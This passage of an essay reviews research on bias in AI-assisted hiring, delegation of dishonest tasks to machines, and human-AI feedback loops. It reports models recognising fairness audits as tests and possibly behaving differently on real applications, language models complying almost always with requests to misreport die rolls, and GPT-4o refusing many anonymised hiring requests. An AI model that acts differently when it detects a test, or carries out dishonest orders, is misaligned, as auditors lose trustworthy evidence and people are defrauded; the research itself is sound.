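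The model without the gender field also misrepresents the managers. It penalizes career breaks, which the managers ignored. Men who took breaks are therefore marked down, though the managers treated them as well as other men. An interpretability method could describe this model perfectly and still lead the firm to run a course on attitudes to career breaks, when the managers' bias was about gender. Kleinberg and colleagues point out more generally that one factor in a model may stand in for another. A firm that wants to learn about its own bias should therefore keep gender in the model it studies, even if it leaves gender out of the one it uses.

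Even the accurate model doesn't show the firm which differences are wrong. The example assumes equal qualifications, which a real firm would have to establish. If a model favours people who can travel, someone has to decide whether the job requires travel. The record also leaves out women who never applied because they had heard how the firm treats them.

The model also can't show what the managers were thinking. They might have disliked working with women, believed wrongly that women leave sooner, or hired whoever their colleagues recommended. Each would call for a different remedy. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interview badly. A model trained on how his recruits performed could predict that women do worse at the job, which would seem to support his judgement. This is a serious problem for De Cremer and Narayanan,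 who want managers to understand the psychology behind their decisions.

The firm didn't really need AI to find this gap, either, since anyone could have compared 60% with 30% in a spreadsheet. A model helps more when many factors interact, but then it needs many cases, so it may not be able to reveal a small firm's biases. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, nobody can tell whether it treated similar applicants alike.

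### Language models as recruiters

A firm can now give its applications to a general-purpose language model instead of training a hiring model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave thirteen models pairs of applications for about 6,000 real American job adverts. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which signalled a man or a woman. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved men more often, by 1.92 percentage points, as one would expect if such models simply reflected society and favoured the groups that employers favour. But ten of the other twelve models, all released in 2024 or later, favoured women by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no reliable difference.

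The pattern for race was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured distinctively white names by 2.12 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Every later model either favoured distinctively Black names or showed no reliable gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap on race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training explain the reversal. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested this more directly in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, a study of 29 models and 177 occupations, by comparing ten models before and after post-training. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

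Those percentages look large partly because the effects were small to begin with. The post-trained models in the study selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In past experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The models didn't reflect employers accurately before post-training either, since they barely responded to qualifications.

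Wang and colleagues' findings about disability give De Cremer and Narayanan some support. In the fully public training data of the Olmo-3 family of models, safety examples that advocate equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than the equivalent examples for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This human omission may well have shaped the models, but the developers made it, so a firm that used the models would learn nothing from it about its own managers.

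Language models can favor their own writing, a bias that doesn't resemble human prejudice and that no firm's old hiring records could have contained. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI was common and had language models produce their own versions. Most of the models preferred their own versions to the human ones, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

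Other audits found bias against women, or none. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models that anyone can download. The models scored women lower for jobs advertised with "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", although those adverts also had different job titles. Adverts that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that a set of older models was more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but that most of the models offered women less money. A firm could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether it asked the model whom to hire or what to pay.

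Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names in their four models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no demographic difference that survived correction for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured. When the comparison was obvious, with identical applications under different names, the models ranked everyone equally. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This complicates counterfactual tests on language models, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently on real applications. The problem doesn't arise for the simple model in the invented example, which can't distinguish a test from a real application.

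A general-purpose model therefore reflects only a little of the firm that uses it. If a firm had replaced GPT-3.5 with Claude 3 Haiku, which had the largest preference for women in Gao and colleagues' audit, its tool would have switched from favouring men to favouring women without any change in its managers. The firm might still learn something about the wording of its job adverts, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results suggest. De Cremer and Narayanan's main example is a model trained on a firm's own hiring records, and the mirror claim is much stronger for such a model than for AI in general.

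### Repairing algorithms or people

Mullainathan defends the belief that technology is easier to fix than people, which De Cremer and Narayanan criticize in business leaders. He has studied bias in both. For a study published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand spent months faxing fictitious résumés to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, but the result didn't show which firms were at fault or how to change them. To find the bias in the health algorithm, he and his colleagues only had to run patients' data through it and compare the results. They built a prototype that would fix the problem, and so did the manufacturer. He writes that training people out of implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

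Mullainathan makes the argument more fully in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, which he wrote with Kleinberg and others. People choose the outcome that a model predicts, the information it receives and the examples it learns from. If a firm has to keep records of these choices, outsiders can trace a disparity to its source, which they usually can't do with a manager's judgement. Both works make this conditional on regulation, and Mullainathan said in 2019 that the United States didn't have the regulation he wanted. Kleinberg and his colleagues also locate the problem in people, since they want safeguards against the biases of those who build algorithms. They disagree with De Cremer and Narayanan mostly about where an organization should put its effort.

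Attempts to correct bias in language models have had mixed results so far. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that they scored résumés with female names slightly higher. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name. The résumés also differed only in the name. Real applications contain career breaks, hobbies and other possible proxies for gender, so deleting names from them would probably achieve less.

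De Cremer and Narayanan respond to the case for repair by arguing that people still deploy and manage the corrected system, so the same biases could "creep back in". For example, a manager might ignore its recommendations when they favour women. That risk is real, but trained managers can slip back into old habits too, so it doesn't favour training over repair. Somebody does have to keep checking after the repair, though. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that human overrides bring back some of the ambiguity of human decisions, but they note that a firm with proper records can see each override. If managers rejected 5% of the men a corrected model recommended and 20% of the women, the firm would have evidence about its current managers, which a model trained on ten-year-old decisions can't provide.

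## Ethical upskilling and keeping people responsible

A firm that finds bias in its managers' decisions still has to get them to decide differently. De Cremer and Narayanan doubt that managers can do so without help, because they think people lack the "ethical maturity" to make sure that AI does good. They attribute this to bounded ethicality, moral disengagement and moral deskilling.

### Why people may not be ready

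Bounded ethicality refers to the limits of thinking that lead well-meaning people to act against their own values. A manager who believes in equal treatment may, without noticing, read a CV more generously because the applicant went to her old university. De Cremer and Narayanan add that these limits matter more in uncertain situations. Because nobody knows how AI will affect society in the long run, they expect people to behave worse when using it. But a recruiter's uncertainty about the future of AI need not affect how confidently she judges an applicant.

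Moral disengagement means feeling less responsible for a harmful act, for instance because a machine seems to have decided it. A manager who would agonize over choosing ten people to dismiss may find it easier to approve a list that software produced.

Moral deskilling is losing the ability to judge moral questions because one has stopped practising. If software settles every dispute over holiday rotas for five years, a manager may not know what to do when an employee brings her a problem the software can't handle. De Cremer and Narayanan cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor for this idea but offer no measurements of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* makes a related argument from research on digital nudges, the prompts and incentives companies use to steer staff. If a company gives bonus points for five-star ratings, employees may start to pursue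 the rating instead of helping the customer. The article warns that AI assistants could make such steering more persuasive, and recommends "ethical boosting", which gets employees to stop and reflect. The worry is reasonable, although a badly chosen sales target can have the same effect without any software.

The fear of deskilling is also slightly at odds with the claim that people aren't good at ethics now, since it assumes that they have a skill to lose. De Cremer and Narayanan could reply that a mediocre skill can still get worse. In any case, people are still responsible when they are unready, just as a surgeon who is out of practice is still responsible for the operation.

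### What managers would learn

De Cremer and Narayanan think that pointing out a mistake is often not enough for ethical upskilling, because people make many of these mistakes unconsciously. Managers should also learn how the mistake came about, how to adjust their behaviour and how to measure their progress. Suppose a manager finds that she has been rejecting good female applicants. She might trace this to relying on referrals from male colleagues, stop asking for referrals, and check her hiring figures again a year later.

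De Cremer and Narayanan also ask managers to stop passing responsibility to algorithms and to stop saying "the algorithm did it." They say managers should get training in difficult ethical dilemmas, particularly those involving technology, and in recognizing the human biases behind an AI system's outputs.

De Cremer and Narayanan admit that firms will need more guidance on how to do this, and they call for research on the technology, the teaching and the way firms organize decisions. They don't say who should interpret the model for managers, how a firm could tell whether the training had worked, or what it should do with a manager who looks at the evidence and disagrees. A manager who says "I reviewed the recommendation and agreed with it" also sounds more responsible than one who says "the algorithm did it", but may have given the decision no more thought.

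### One hiring decision, two arrangements

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which AI recommends a decision and a person approves or rejects it. De Cremer and Narayanan prefer AI-in-the-loop, where the person makes the decision and AI only informs it.

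Suppose that 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply for a job, and a manager can interview ten of them. De Cremer and Narayanan don't set out the steps, but the two arrangements might work like this:

| Stage | Human-in-the-loop | AI-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone applies | The firm sets up software to score applicants | An analyst shows the manager that a model of her past decisions favours men |
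| First selection | The software recommends ten people | The manager reads the applications and picks ten people |
| Check | The manager looks over the list and may replace some names | The software reports that she picked eight men and two women |
| Final decision | The manager approves the list | The manager rereads the applications of the women she rejected and settles the list |
| A rejected applicant complains | The manager has to explain a score that she didn't produce | The manager explains her own reasons |

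With AI-in-the-loop, firms lose much of the time they buy such software to save. At about a minute per application, the manager would need more than three hours to read all 200. That is manageable for one job, but not for a company that receives 50,000 applications a year.

Information is also harder to separate from advice than it seems. A manager who learns that she picked eight men and two women will probably take it as a hint to pick more women. She could then swap in three women at random without asking why she had overlooked them. AI-in-the-loop gives her a chance to think about her decision but can't ensure that she does.

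### Delegation and cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned four extra cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some people with a machine wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 2 whenever the roll was a 2. Others chose whether the machine would learn from examples that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. A third group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

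About 95% of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose training data and 15% of those who set a goal. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same as in the first study.

The 15% figure depends on a strict definition, since anyone who set the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers reported instead. The most anyone could gain by cheating was only 25 cents.

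These results support De Cremer and Narayanan's worry about delegation and suggest that the way people instruct the tool matters a great deal. A manager who has to type "reject everyone over 50" must face what she is asking for. If she can set a dial to "energetic team", she may get the same result without putting it into words. It is less clear that people cheated because they *felt* less responsible, since Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no pattern they could interpret.

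They also had 390 people write instructions in plain language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, but they found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. In a later experiment, people had to declare earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference. The large fall in honesty in the first two studies therefore seems to come more from vague controls than from people's willingness to ask a machine for things they wouldn't ask of a person.

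But the human and AI agents behaved very differently. When people asked for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Across the die and tax experiments, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, although refusing cost them money. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not describe the models that firms use now. Still, the comparison suggests a drawback of delegation that De Cremer and Narayanan don't discuss. An employee may refuse a manager's dishonest order, and the manager loses that check if she gives the order to software that always complies.

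Köbis and colleagues tested several warnings meant to stop the models from cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did much less to stop the three newer models. De Cremer and Narayanan are probably right that fixed rules can't cover every new situation, but a specific rule worked better against a known kind of cheating than a reminder about broad values.

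### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

The best evidence that people can learn from an algorithm that mirrors their biases comes from Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*. As Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, they ran nine experiments in which people rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. Participants saw relevant details, such as star ratings, and irrelevant ones, such as a driver's photograph or a name that suggested the host's race. The researchers then showed each participant a summary of either their own ratings or the ratings of an algorithm trained on their own, named a bias that might have affected the ratings, and asked how much it had affected them.

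Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the researchers showed them their own ratings and falsely said that an algorithm had made them. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They made more corrections when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result.

Morewedge's explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. A manager who wonders whether she is biased remembers that she didn't think about race and concludes that she hired on merit. When she judges someone else's decisions, she can't see their thoughts, so she looks at whom they hired. She judges an algorithm the same way.

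This is close to what De Cremer and Narayanan hoped for, but it doesn't require AI. Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own choices. A firm could therefore try showing managers one another's decisions with the names removed, which would be cheaper than training a model.

Morewedge notes that people tend to blame an algorithm for bias even when it learned that bias from them. Participants may have corrected the ratings more readily because they didn't think of them as their own. If so, showing people their biases through an algorithm works partly because they can blame the algorithm, which is the excuse De Cremer and Narayanan want to abolish. A manager who corrects an algorithm's ratings has done something useful, but she has become more ethical only if she also rates the next group more fairly.

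### Following a biased algorithm

People do worse when they see biased output while making a new decision. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 German speakers short profiles of job applicants, each with a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. For half of the participants, applicants with Turkish names scored ten percentage points lower than equally qualified Germans. Only 41% of these participants said afterwards that the algorithm had favoured Germans, even though the question suggested the possibility. People with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to notice.

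The participants didn't simply accept the algorithm's scores. Those with biased scores changed them by about a quarter more in total than those with fair scores, and were more often dissatisfied with the algorithm's final selection. But the people who changed the scores most were no more likely to report the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some participants noticed that individual scores were wrong without seeing the pattern. Noticing a wrong score may be enough to help a particular applicant, but ethical upskilling depends on seeing the pattern. Most participants had no experience in human resources, so professional recruiters might do better.

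Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found people agreeing much more closely with the AI. They had 528 Americans choose three of five candidates for each job, with four minutes to decide. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers made up the AI recommendations to control how biased they were. Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the recommendations for well-paid jobs all went to one group, participants gave that group two of the three places about 90% of the time. When the bias was moderate, the researchers found no significant difference between participants' choices and the recommendations.

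The 90% figure is less extreme than it sounds, because participants had to choose three people from two equally qualified pairs and so had to favour one group in every round. Following the AI was an easy way to break the tie, and the other group still got one place. But if a firm broke thousands of ties in the same direction, it would disadvantage the other group's applicants. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as low in quality shifted strongly towards non-white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates.

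Wilson and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that AI bias is really human bias. Their participants chose fairly on their own but unfairly with a biased system, so a manager who works with a biased tool could pick up a bias that she didn't have before. However, people in an online experiment may behave better than usual, and employers have discriminated without AI.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed that this can happen gradually. They asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and trained a model on the answers. The first participants said "sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%, and the model exaggerated this bias by saying "sad" 65% of the time. Fifty new participants then gave their own answer for each group of faces before seeing the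 model's. They said "sad" 49.9% of the time at the start and 61.4% by the last round. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not become more likely to say "sad".

In an AI-in-the-loop design, the AI can influence a manager's later judgments even if she makes up her mind before she looks at the screen. Glickman and Sharot's participants decided first, and the model still changed their later answers. It would probably be safer if the software gave no verdict on individual applicants.

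In another of their experiments, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, though participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. So people can learn to judge better from an accurate algorithm, without studying their own mistakes. This is harder to apply to ethics, where there is often no agreed answer, but a firm might still teach its managers more with a corrected model than with a biased one.

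### Record or advice

These experiments may have turned out so differently because participants had different ideas of what they were looking at. Celiktutan and colleagues asked participants only to judge finished ratings. Participants in the hiring experiments had a new decision to make and treated the output as advice. De Cremer and Narayanan draw a similar distinction when they say that managers should use AI's outputs to learn from past mistakes, not simply as recommendations.

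This explanation is plausible, but none of these researchers tested it on its own. Celiktutan and colleagues also told people which bias to look for, while Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their study. In a better test, researchers would give all managers the same model output and the same warning about bias, then tell half of them that the output was a record of their past decisions and the other half that it was a recommendation.

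If the explanation is right, it counts against De Cremer and Narayanan's main example, in which the model that teaches managers about their biases also helps them recruit. The managers would get biased advice and a lesson about bias from the same model. This is another reason for a firm to study such a model without using it to hire anyone.

Even then, the organization would have to explain clearly what its managers were seeing. Glickman and Sharot showed people AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of them white men. Afterwards, participants more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, even though the pictures weren't advice about anyone.

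None of these researchers followed managers at work to see whether their decisions became fairer and stayed that way. In Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Morewedge said his team's work was at an early stage, but he thought it could help train people to overcome bias. Wilson and colleagues came closest to testing such training. Some of their participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations and resembles exercises in workplace bias training. These participants then chose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often. The University of Washington reported this as a 13% drop in bias, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Participants also took the test and made their choices in a single session of about 25 minutes.

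### Who answers in law

The law can hold a company responsible whether or not its managers feel responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information from the airline's website chatbot about a bereavement travel discount. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this version of "the algorithm did it" and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned the company's liability, not any manager's.

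Discrimination law can also apply regardless of a manager's intentions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the American "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the majority group's rate counts as initial evidence of discrimination. A firm that hired 60% of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants would fail this test and have to show that its criteria were relevant to the job. De Cremer and Narayanan think judging outcomes misses what makes a decision ethical, but a rejected applicant can prove an unequal outcome much more easily than a manager's motive.

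The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and so imposes duties on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The people who oversee such a system must have the necessary competence, training and authority, so the Act gives firms a legal reason to train them. An amendment postponed these duties for hiring systems until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

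This oversight still relies on a human in the loop, and a trained overseer may follow biased scores, as Wilson and colleagues' participants did. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that there is too little regulation to protect people's ability to decide for themselves when they work with AI. They call for more impact assessments and rules that cover unintentional harms. Caliskan also told the University of Washington that she didn't want to place all responsibility on the people who use AI, because the scientists who build these systems know the risks and need to reduce the bias.
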